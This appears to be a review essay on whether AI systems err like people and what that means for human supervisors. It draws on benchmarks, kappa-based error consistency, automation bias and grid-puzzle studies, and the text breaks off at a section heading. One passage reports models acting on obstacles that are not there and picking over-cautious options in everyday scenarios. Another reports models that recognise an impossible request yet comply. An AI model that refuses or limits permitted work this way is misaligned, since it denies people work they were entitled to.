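# Do AI errors resemble human errors, and can supervisors anticipate them?

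## How to tell whether two sets of errors are alike

People supervise AI systems in many lines of work. A radiologist reads scans alongside software that marks suspicious spots, a driver watches over a self-driving car, and an engineer reviews the work of an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. Supervisors are supposed to notice and correct the system's mistakes, and lawmakers rely on them to do so. The European AI Act explicitly requires human oversight in high-stakes uses (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond AI advice*). But supervisors can't check everything with equal care, so they have to guess where the mistakes will be. Most of what they know about mistakes comes from watching people make them, and that knowledge helps only if AI systems make mistakes in roughly the same places as people.

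People and AI models can fail on very different tasks, as two mistakes from one research project show. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of very easy questions. While building it, the researchers had four people list the capital letters in a sentence, and three of them left a letter out or added one. The test also includes a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies got it wrong. Anyone who has proofread a form knows to double-check the list of capitals, but hardly anyone would think to recount four mugs. The miscount is close to a pure example of a non-human error, a mistake that almost no competent person would make on the same question.

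A supervisor shouldn't necessarily prefer an AI that makes human-like errors. These errors are easier to anticipate but may be harder to see, because someone checking a list of capitals, for example, can make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. The mug error is easy to see for anyone who looks.

### Four kinds of resemblance

Two judges who are each right 90% of the time make the same number of mistakes, but they may make them on different cases or in different ways. Telling whether their errors are alike therefore requires comparing which cases each judge gets wrong, and how.

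Two sets of errors can be alike in that they fall on the same cases, as when a radiologist and a program miss the same tumours. A stricter standard also requires the wrong answers to match. Two drivers may misread the same dirty speed sign but give different wrong answers, one reading the 30 as an 80 and the other mistaking the sign for an advertisement.

A looser resemblance is difficulty alignment, where the AI fails more often on the cases that people find harder. This can hold even if the AI and people rarely fail on the same case. Suppose a program misses 2% of the tumours that radiologists find easy and 30% of those they find hard. Its misses might differ from any one radiologist's, but the radiologist would still know when to be careful. To measure this, researchers need a difficulty scale based on human performance. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*,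 built one for distorted photographs. For each distortion, they took the drop in human accuracy from clean images (after a transformation that stretches the ends of the percentage scale) and divided it by the spread of people's scores on the clean images. A blur and a loss of contrast then count as equally hard if they reduce people's accuracy equally, whatever the filter settings.

Errors can also be alike in cause, which is by far the hardest similarity to establish. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy. Their example is Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that work differently but always return the same list.

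One way to look for the cause of a wrong answer is to reconstruct a rule that would produce it. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, did this for puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. They started with a program that solves the puzzle correctly, had a language model propose small edits, and kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that some person or model had drawn. One of these programs picks the rightmost object where the true rule picks the least common one. The mistaken rule fits the first two examples but not the third, so a hurried person might plausibly settle on it. But for the human errors they could reproduce, they found a median of two different programs per wrong grid, and they say explicitly that such a program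 does not describe how anyone arrived at the rule.

Changing the question can help show why a model made an error. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, describe models that recommend walking to a car wash 50 metres away because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed. When *The Model Says Walk* (2026) put a similar question to seven open-weight models, six preferred walking in every phrasing. Hiding or contradicting the distance pushed all seven towards driving, while changing the stated goal had small and inconsistent effects, so the answers depended mostly on the distance. Wu and colleagues add that models that detected a problem of this sort but still followed the misleading framing could often supply the missing common sense once that framing was removed, which makes ignorance an unlikely explanation in those cases. These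 results don't show whether a person who gave the same answer would do so for the same reason. Testing that would require putting the same altered questions to people.

Two sets of errors can be alike in all of these ways and still differ in whether they come with warning signs. People working beyond their competence often hesitate or say "I think", and their colleagues learn to notice. Language models hedge too. Kelly and colleagues had another model label the failures on their test, and it found doubt or an alternative answer in 39% of the failures of Anthropic's models, 14% of those of Google's and 7% of those of OpenAI's. (A second labelling model put the shares at 26%, 10% and 6%.) Nobody labelled the correct answers, so these figures can't show whether Anthropic's models give better warning; they may hedge just as often when they are right. A warning sign is useful only if it is rarer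 when the system is right. Disagreement between repeated attempts is another possible sign, and how useful it can be depends on the model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from such variation.

### Error consistency

For errors that fall on the same cases there is a standard measure, error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced to compare people with image-recognition networks. It asks how far two decision-makers are right and wrong on the same cases, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The correction is necessary because two accurate judges agree most of the time no matter how they work. The measure borrows Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters:

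kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what two unrelated judges with the same accuracies, p1 and p2, would reach by luck:

expected agreement = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Suppose a person and an AI each get 90 of 100 cases right. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their expected agreement is 0.82. Their actual agreement depends on how many of the ten errors each makes fall on the same cases.

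| Errors in common | Both right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 81 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0 | 80 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

With six errors in common, kappa is 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56. With one, kappa is zero, because one common error is the number expected by chance. With none, the two sets of errors overlap slightly less than expected by chance, and kappa is just below zero. Observed agreement is at least 80% in every row, so the raw figure tells us little about whether the errors are alike.

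*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive reading of kappa for cases where the AI and the person are equally accurate. If the AI copied the person's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of cases and otherwise performed independently at the same accuracy, kappa would equal that fraction. A kappa of 0.56 would mean the AI's errors were as similar to the person's as if it had copied them on 56% of cases.

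Kappa is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. Suppose the person still makes ten errors in 100 cases and the AI makes only two, both on cases the person also got wrong. Expected agreement is 0.884 and observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is only 0.31, the highest value possible with those accuracies. If only one of them makes errors, kappa is zero, and if neither does, it is undefined. A supervisor can therefore have a low kappa with a much more accurate AI even though they would have missed everything the AI missed. To estimate what a supervisor could catch, it helps to look also at a simpler figure, the share of the AI's errors that the person makes too.

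Kappa is also noisy. In the 100-case example, one more or one fewer shared error changes it by 0.11. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of judges with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 cases, which is more than many experiments with human participants collect for a single condition. Easy material makes kappa less reliable, since there are few errors to compare, and alignment can look high simply because hardly anyone fails.

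A kappa of, say, 0.3 between people and a model also means little on its own. Xu and colleagues argue for comparing it with the kappa between pairs of people. If two people agree no better than chance on which badly distorted pictures they can recognise, we can't expect a model to agree with them either.

### Comparing the wrong answers

Error consistency takes into account only whether each answer is right or wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two hypothetical systems with nearly equal accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats while the other mistakes them for books. Error consistency treats these as the same mistake. To distinguish them, the paper proposes misclassification agreement, which applies Cohen's kappa to the systems' answers in the cases both got wrong.

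Suppose the six common errors in the example above are all pictures of bears. The person and the AI each call three of them cats and three books, but they choose the same wrong word on only four of the six, so observed agreement is 4/6, or about 0.67. Two judges answering independently in those proportions would match half the time, so misclassification agreement is (0.67 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.33. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues compare this to marking a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong option may share a misunderstanding of the course, or the question may have been ambiguous.

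The measure requires many cases that both sides got wrong, and six is far too few for a serious estimate. It also requires more than two possible answers. If the only choices are "cancer" and "no cancer", two readers who are both wrong about a case must have given the same answer, so comparing their wrong answers adds no information.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each option. If one model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, their probabilities are nearly identical, but comparing only their final answers would count this as a disagreement. The method suits comparisons between models, but people usually give an answer without a probability, so cruder measures based on final answers remain the norm for comparing people with models.

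### What supervisors believe and what they catch

All of these measures compare the AI with a person who works separately, whereas a supervisor decides whether to accept the AI's recommendations. Some of the vocabulary for describing the supervisor's position comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). A system's error boundary separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. The paper's example is a program that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital and that might fail for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure. The supervisor's mental model is a set of beliefs about what the system can do and when it fails. Where these beliefs don't match the error boundary, the supervisor either trusts a wrong recommendation or overrides a right one.

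Some of the mismatch may be beyond the supervisor's control. A doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking the prescribed pills, which the program has no record of, while the program uses trends in the data that the doctor never sees. If the program's failures depend on something the supervisor can't see, they will look random however long the two work together.

The detection rate is the share of a system's errors that the supervisor notices and corrects. If the AI makes ten errors and the supervisor corrects seven, the rate is 70%. Noticing an error without correcting it doesn't count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell good advice from bad and to act on the difference. A detection rate should come with the number of correct outputs that the supervisor overrode, because someone who rejects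 every output catches every error but also discards all the correct work.

Automation bias lowers the detection rate. It is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output when one would have judged correctly without it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) distinguish errors of commission, where people act on a wrong recommendation without checking it, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system raised no alarm.

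A low kappa is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a supervisor will catch the AI's errors. It means that a person judging alone would often be right where the AI is wrong, but a person who has seen the AI's answer may still miss the mistake. In the bottom row of the table, the person working alone is right on all ten items that the AI gets wrong. The same person reviewing the AI's output might catch all ten errors or only three, depending on how the AI's answer influences their judgement, and kappa would be −0.11 either way. A supervisor may also spot a mistake that he or she would have made alone, since checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing one.

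Berger and colleagues measured how AI advice influences people's answers, using ten datasets that range from skin-cancer diagnosis to the detection of faked videos. When people were right at first and the AI then offered a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched only 34% of the time. Since they also kept their wrong answers 66% of the time, a good part of the 80% looks like reluctance to change their minds rather than good judgement.

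*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that AI advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. The rate rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on the same wrong answer. The 1.7% is lower than the 20% of right answers that people gave up in Berger and colleagues' data, but the two figures should not be compared directly, because the 1.7% appears to be out of all initially correct answers, including those where the AI was also right.

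Both studies depend on people reaching their own answer before seeing the machine's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same design and notes that even this cannot show whether a person relied on the AI or simply agreed with it when their first answer matches its advice. Many supervisors never form a first answer. A driver sees what the car is already doing, and an engineer opens finished code. Without an earlier judgement to hold on to, they may well catch fewer errors than the 80% figure would lead us to expect.

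## The view that AI errors are unlike human errors

Many workplaces have routines that reflect long experience with human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because a dealer who does one task for too long makes mistakes. Hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments so that none is left inside the patient. Schneier and Sanders (2025), who write on technology and security, argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that routines like these suit human errors, and that AI errors differ enough to need new ones.

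Human mistakes, they write, tend to occur at the edge of a person's knowledge and to cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to being bad at calculus. In their view, language models' errors are spread evenly across subjects, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

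If this is true, many ordinary ways of checking work would fail with AI. An editor who finds a wrong date in a chapter will look harder at the other dates, because the writer was probably careless with them too. If errors are scattered at random, one wrong date is no reason to distrust the next. A correct answer to a hard question is also no assurance that a model will get the basics right. Schneier and Sanders give the example of a model that correctly analyses what makes a product profitable but may then forget what money is. One remedy they suggest is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers, which a person would not tolerate. Another is to train models to make more human-like mistakes.

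They concede that some of the odd behavior resembles that of people. Small changes in wording alter a model's answers, as they do people's answers to opinion polls. Some models remember the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, as people perhaps do. The essay gives examples but no measurements, and the models it describes are now nearly two years old, so the case that AI errors are unlike human ones depends on what researchers have measured since.

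### Easy questions that models get wrong

This unevenness is commonly called the jagged frontier. A line drawn around all the tasks a person can do would be fairly smooth, since someone who can solve hard equations can usually count to ten. The line around an AI system's abilities zigzags, including some research mathematics but excluding a few things that most children can do. Kelly and colleagues credit the idea to a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues and to remarks by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024.

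*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues, is the source of the coffee-mug question and the most detailed survey so far of where AI performance dips. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has one seed question and three variants, which change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of the picture but require the same skill. They asked each of 18 models every question six times, and the models had no access to search or other tools.

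They wanted to know whether a model gets an easy question right every time, which the usual scores don't show. One common score, pass@4, is the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. The stricter pass^4 is the chance that all four succeed. If a model gets c of its six attempts right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, then

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − c, 4) / C(6, 4)

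pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

| Right answers out of six | Single-try accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

A model that answers a question correctly in two of four attempts has a perfect pass@4 and a pass^4 of zero on that question. The exam's main score, family pass^4, is the product of the pass^4 values of the four questions in a family, which is the chance of sixteen correct answers in a row.

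The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, and each had a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six attempts. The rest came from questions it sometimes got right, so a supervisor who has watched a model count mugs correctly can't assume it will do so next time.

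The exam's best evidence for a real difference between people and models is that they had trouble with different tasks. Four people answered each of the 315 candidate seed questions with pen and paper. They did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76% right) and on reasoning and language (77%), and best on vision (84%). The models had the opposite order, from 98% on the mathematical tasks down to 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. People had the most trouble with logical deduction, which models almost always solved, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy.

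That correlation is imprecise because it rests on only 19 categories, with a rough 95% interval of about −0.85 to −0.25. The human figures also cover all the candidate questions, while the model figures cover only the seeds that survived into the final exam. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because the five models used in writing the questions showed the same order across all 315. I expect a calculator and a spell-checker would remove many of the human errors, but a supervisor's sense of what is difficult comes largely from working without such tools.

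Agreement among people did not predict model accuracy within the final exam either. Models got 89% of answers right on the seeds that all four people had solved and 93% on those that only three had solved, though with four people per question, the difference between three and four is partly luck.

### What a collection of failures can show

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question for the exam only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts and such a failure would look "logically absurd". They then kept a family of questions only if at least three of the four people had solved its seed. An error on the finished exam is therefore close to a non-human error by design. The exam can't show how often such errors occur in everyday work, or what share of all AI errors they make up. It wasn't tailored to defeat particular models, since 16 of the 18 tested came out after the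 researchers had finished collecting questions.

Even after the filtering, a single person got 90.8% of the final seed questions right, while GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right on the whole exam. Someone with an independent 9.2% chance of error on every question would get sixteen in a row right only about 21% of the time. Nobody gave people the variants or the repeats, so their real score is unknown and may well be higher. Still, a model can have a disappointing family pass^4 without being less reliable than a person. The reversed order of difficulty is much better evidence that the model's errors differ from human ones.

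The car-wash question has a similar history. It spread on social media in February 2026 because the wrong answer was funny. Wunderlich put it to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post for the software company Opper. On a single try, 11 models gave the correct answer, "drive", but only five did so in all ten further runs. One model that passed the first test argued that driving 50 metres pollutes less than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In the ten later runs it repeated this argument but concluded "walk", which is hard to imagine a person doing.

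Wunderlich also had a polling firm put the question to 10,000 people, and 28.5% of them chose "walk". Some were surely clicking without reading, but random clicking could explain the whole figure only if 57% of respondents had done it. So the best-known example of an absurd AI mistake is one that a fair number of people make, at least when they answer quickly.

Knowing only the car-wash joke can also lead supervisors to watch for the rarer mistake. *The Model Says Walk* describes a test of 100 everyday scenarios, each in two versions. In one, an unstated fact rules out the tempting choice, as when someone has to move a couch that is too heavy to carry. In the other, a small edit, such as changing the couch to a lamp, removes the obstacle. All ten models tested, in versions available in July 2026, erred more often by acting on an obstacle that wasn't there than by missing a real one, which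 is the mistake in the car-wash joke. They acted on absent obstacles in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 consistently chose the over-cautious option in 19 of the 100 scenarios without the obstacle, and it missed almost no real ones.

The human figure in that comparison somewhat overstates human performance, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios. Wu and colleagues give no human figure for their 1,145 tasks with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. But they kept tasks on which a test model had failed, and they say the collection doesn't estimate how often models fall into such traps in everyday use.

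### Errors on distorted pictures

Research on vision avoids much of this selection problem, because researchers distort ordinary photographs in a fixed way and then compare which ones people and networks get wrong. Geirhos and colleagues began this line of work in 2020, when they introduced error consistency, which uses kappa to measure how much two observers' errors overlap beyond what chance would produce. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 labels, and image-recognition networks classified the same pictures. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, it was 0.068, barely above chance. A network designed to imitate the primate visual system did no better, at 0.066, and its errors overlapped far more with ResNet-50's, at 0.711.

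Xu and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with newer models and with their scale of human difficulty, which let them examine mild and severe distortions separately. They found that one person's misreading of a picture predicted whether another person would misread it better than it predicted whether any of the models would. A supervisor who has learned which blurry pictures confuse a colleague has therefore learned less about which ones will confuse the software than about which ones will confuse another person.

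The size of the gap depends on the model and the picture. Models trained on both images and text came closest to people throughout. Convolutional networks, the older design, were closer to people than vision transformers on mildly distorted pictures but further from them on badly distorted ones. Some mild distortions made a picture look like one particular wrong thing, and some of these misled both people and models. Only four people saw each condition, so the finer distinctions are somewhat uncertain.

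Blurring pictures before giving them to a vision model can bring its agreement with people fairly close to the agreement between people, which Xu and colleagues call a ceiling that no model approaches. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same benchmark in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. The model's average kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, closing half the gap between the previous record of 0.31 and the average of 0.43 between people. They argue that the human eye and early visual system pass on little fine detail in a fifth of a second, and that the model had been relying on detail that people never received. At least part of the difference between human and machine errors in these experiments came from the visual detail available to each.

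The blur also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, which is the human average. Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest kappa with people that any model could reach on this benchmark at each level of accuracy. This maximum is greatest at 67% accuracy, where it is 0.674, and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%.

On a newer set of distortions, *LAION-C* (2025) reports kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 and concludes that the differences from people are still quite large. But only one person saw each picture, so there is no measure of agreement between people to compare these figures with. None of these experiments resembles a radiologist studying a scan for several minutes. Wolff and colleagues point out that people make fewer errors when they have more time, and that a larger share of those errors come from lapses of attention.

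### Scattered or clustered

Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI errors do not cluster is the weakest part of their case. Mistakes in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounts, made up 73% of wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, according to an AI model that labelled them. A second model put the share at 72%. This is partly because 58% of the exam's questions include a picture, but the models were also less reliable on those questions. The best nine had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text-only questions and 64% to 89% on questions with a picture. The wrong answers were not always bizarre, either. In 40% of the failures (32% by the second model's count), the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, a mistake a hurried person might also make.

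On closer inspection, the errors are harder to anticipate. A model that fails one question because it lacks a skill should tend to fail the other three in the family, but Kelly and colleagues found only a weak tendency of this sort. Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 was 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions had been independent. For the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on just one question. This supports Schneier and Sanders, though nobody has tested whether people's slips on such easy questions cluster any more than the models' failures do.

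However, different models often failed on the same question. In one family of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models got the same question wrong at least once. That question accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three combined. The people who checked the family had found its questions consistent and unambiguous. They didn't see what makes that question hard for models, and another model's failure would have been a better warning than a person's sense of difficulty.

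A model's weak spots can also change with its reasoning setting. When Gemini 4 Carbon was set to reason at length, its family pass^4 was 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 69.9% on vision tasks. At the low setting, the vision score was almost the same, at 66.8%, but the score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell to 55.1%. Someone who had learned to double-check only the vision tasks would miss the new errors in the others.

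Word puzzles offer a test that was not built by collecting failures. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used 58 consecutive daily puzzles from the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, in which players form words from seven letters. They compared the results of 10,000 players per puzzle with those of models from three families, none of them the largest of its day. The words that people missed more often tended to be the ones that models missed more often, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.42. This alignment is modest, and it is in the opposite direction to the exam's −0.64. Both results can be right, because the exam compares different kinds of task and the puzzles compare words within a single task. People may be able to guess which words will be hard for a model but be quite wrong about which tasks will be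 hard for it.

Even within the puzzles, the models missed some words that most players found. About 91% of players found "data", but the models missed it 94% of the time. They also missed "papa", "loll" and "acai", which more than 80% of players found. (Players could use hints, so their figures are slightly inflated.) Tuck and Verma noticed that such misses often involve doubled consonants, repeated letters or borrowed words. A supervisor could learn that pattern from a list of the model's failures, but would be unlikely to guess it from playing the game.

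Models do sometimes show signs of doubt, such as the hedging that Kelly and colleagues counted in wrong answers. Wu and colleagues also found that in 44% of their tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 recognised that the request was impossible but went along with it anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.5%. A reviewer might find the warning in such an answer by reading all of it, but would miss it by skipping to the plan at the end.

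## The view that people and machines err in similar ways

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and a question that is ambiguous to a person is often ambiguous to a model too. If the wording or the evidence suggests a wrong answer, both may give it. A supervisor would then recognise many of a model's mistakes from having seen colleagues or pupils make them.

School exams allow a direct test of this view, because teachers can count how many students choose each wrong answer. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, used 3,202 questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. A model picking among the wrong options at random would choose the students' most common wrong answer a third of the time. When Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 models got a question wrong, they chose it 49% to 59% of the time. Even the smallest model, which got more than half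 of the questions wrong, chose it in 52% of its errors. A popular wrong option is usually a plausible one, so the match may come as much from the questions as from anything the models learned from people.

People absorbed in one task can overlook something important in plain view. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes a similar failure in models, which leave out safety-critical signals when given a narrow task, even though they can report them otherwise.

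### Reconstructing the wrong rule

The most detailed evidence comes from LeGris and colleagues, who searched for the rules behind wrong answers to puzzles with coloured grids. More than 1,700 people had already attempted the 800 puzzles. The researchers discarded blank grids, copies of the displayed grids and probable misclicks, which left 6,261 distinct wrong answers. They also had two open-weight models try 400 of the puzzles ten times each. Qwen3.5-27B ran at one setting and GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Together, the models produced 4,166 distinct wrong answers.

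The researchers searched for small edits to each puzzle's correct program that would reproduce the wrong answers. The programs use a small language with 160 operations, such as rotating a grid or finding its rarest colour. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed fifteen sets of edits, none longer than eight lines. On all but the smallest grids, the researchers accepted a match even if up to two cells differed.

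In one puzzle, the solver has to arrange four copies of the input in a square, turning each copy a further quarter-turn clockwise. A miniature version, with letters for colours, shows the correct answer and a frequent wrong one:

```
Input     Correct answer     Frequent wrong answer

A B       A B C A            A B A B
C D       C D D B            C D C D
          B D D C            A B A B
          A C B A            C D C D
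```

Deleting the rotations from the correct program reproduces the wrong answer some people gave. Others reflected the copies instead of rotating them, and a different edit to the program reproduces that error.

Small edits of this kind reproduced 49% of the human errors and 51% to 63% of the models' errors, depending on the model and its setting. The reconstructed rules tended to be simpler than the correct ones. Because the procedure itself shortens programs, LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers and counted only the extra shortening in the wrong ones. Many of the wrong rules worked for some but not all of the puzzle's examples. The table compares people and models on the 400 puzzles that both attempted.

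| | Correct on a single try | Extra shortening of the rule (percentage points) | Wrong rules that fit some examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 14 | 22% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 25 | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 21 | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 15 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 15 | 34% |

With more reasoning effort, GPT-OSS-120B produced fewer wrong rules, and those it did produce were less simple and fit the evidence more closely. LeGris and colleagues compare this to satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. The most common error among both people and models was relying on the wrong feature, as in a rule that picked the rightmost object instead of the least common one. This accounted for 45% of the reconstructed human errors and 43% to 64% of the models' errors. A language model assigned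 these categories. When the researchers tested the whole procedure on planted errors of known types, it identified the right type about three times in four.

They also trained three classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by the operations that each reconstructed program had gained or lost. The test used 56 puzzles that people and both models, at every setting, had sometimes failed. Given one human error and one machine error on the same puzzle, the classifiers correctly identified which was which 65% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was higher for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort (68% to 77%). For the two configurations that outperformed people, it was 57% to 63%, which is not reliably better than guessing.

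The results don't establish that strong models' errors are indistinguishable from human ones. The stronger configurations made fewer errors, so the classifiers had about 200 examples from each to learn from, compared with 700 to 1,000 from each of the weaker ones. The classifiers also saw only counts of operations, and a person looking at the grids might notice more. Some differences did appear, with models more often adding an arithmetic step and people more often skipping a single drawing or colouring step.

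### Everyday questions and misleading sentences

The grid puzzles are unlike most work, but small changes in wording also mislead both people and models in ordinary situations. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) wrote 433 short scenarios, each with a missing word and two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the missing word is whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". This is easy for both people and models. If the soup is on the table instead, the correct answer is "colder", but both often still answer "warmer".

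A detail that should make no difference can change people's answers. When the scenario had coffee on the table, 79% of people saw that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when the scenario had stew instead. People who saw the same questions again tended to repeat their mistakes, and some defended them in writing, so the errors were not mere carelessness.

The study compared 142 people with 46 models. Of these models, 42 were open-weight, ranging from the old GPT-2 XL to Gemma 4 31B, and the others were GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google, matched people most closely. Its scores correlated with human accuracy at 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and question format, but at only 0.40 on the questions that varied only an irrelevant detail. It also reasoned less accurately than people, answering 61% of questions correctly compared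 with their 71%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% and resembled people less, because they avoided mistakes that people often made.

Studdiford and Lupyan looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether the object north of Ali was a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation that mattered, such as north or south. Switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the match with people more than switching off random heads did, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads reduced it less than random. They conclude that people and models both reason about everyday events largely by matching patterns. The evidence for people is indirect because the experiment altered only models. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also harmed accuracy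 more, so some of the lost resemblance may be due to general damage.

Some sentences, which linguists call garden-path sentences, mislead almost everyone. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers tend to assume that the man hunted the deer, until "ran" shows that "the deer" begins a new clause. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested people and 31 models on four types of garden path and three other confusing constructions. The models came from OpenAI's GPT and o-series, Llama 3.2, Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and a set of small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

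For sentences like the one about the deer, only 13% of people gave the intended answer, that the man did not hunt it, though the sentence doesn't actually say what he hunted. GPT-5 gave that answer 32% of the time at low reasoning effort and 87% at high effort. At low effort, it got 47% of all the garden-path questions right and 94% of the others, which include tangled sentences like "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." People got 26% of the garden-path questions and 32% of the others right. Amouyal and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the tangled sentences strain memory, where models have an advantage over people, while garden-path sentences require readers to discard their first interpretation.

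The human scores are so low partly because each word appeared for only 0.4 seconds and participants could not look back. A better sign of human-like difficulty is a lower score on the confusing sentence than on a plain version of it. Amouyal and colleagues found this gap mostly in models of middling ability, since the weakest did badly on both versions and the strongest did well on both.

A misreading can also influence what a model writes next. After reading a garden-path sentence, people are slightly more likely to continue "While the nurse washed" with an object, such as "the baby", as if they still had the abandoned reading in mind. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found the same tendency in open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. These models form an internal representation of "the deer" before they reach "ran" and never revise it, so it still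 affects later text. Replacing that representation removed almost all of the effect in the two largest models Ding examined this way.

This explanation depends on how such models process text, and psychologists have other explanations for why misreadings linger in people. The effect also differs in size between models and people. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports that models assign low probabilities to the words where people slow down in garden-path sentences, but not low enough to account for how much they slow down.

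Some other human weaknesses don't appear in models. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, management decisions designed to provoke six well-known biases. Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, appeared in the human direction. On four of the other five, all seven models leaned in the opposite direction from people. Each bias was tested with five scenarios, and only the reversal for framing was statistically reliable. Framing bias leads people to choose differently depending on whether an option sounds like a gain or a loss. A supervisor who corrected a model's advice for the human framing bias could therefore make it worse. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the models' sensitivity to irrelevant details, unlike its effect on the grid puzzles. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*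 (2026) finds that the latest commercial models no longer make the bias errors that earlier studies reported on classic tests.

### The same kinds of mistakes on different cases

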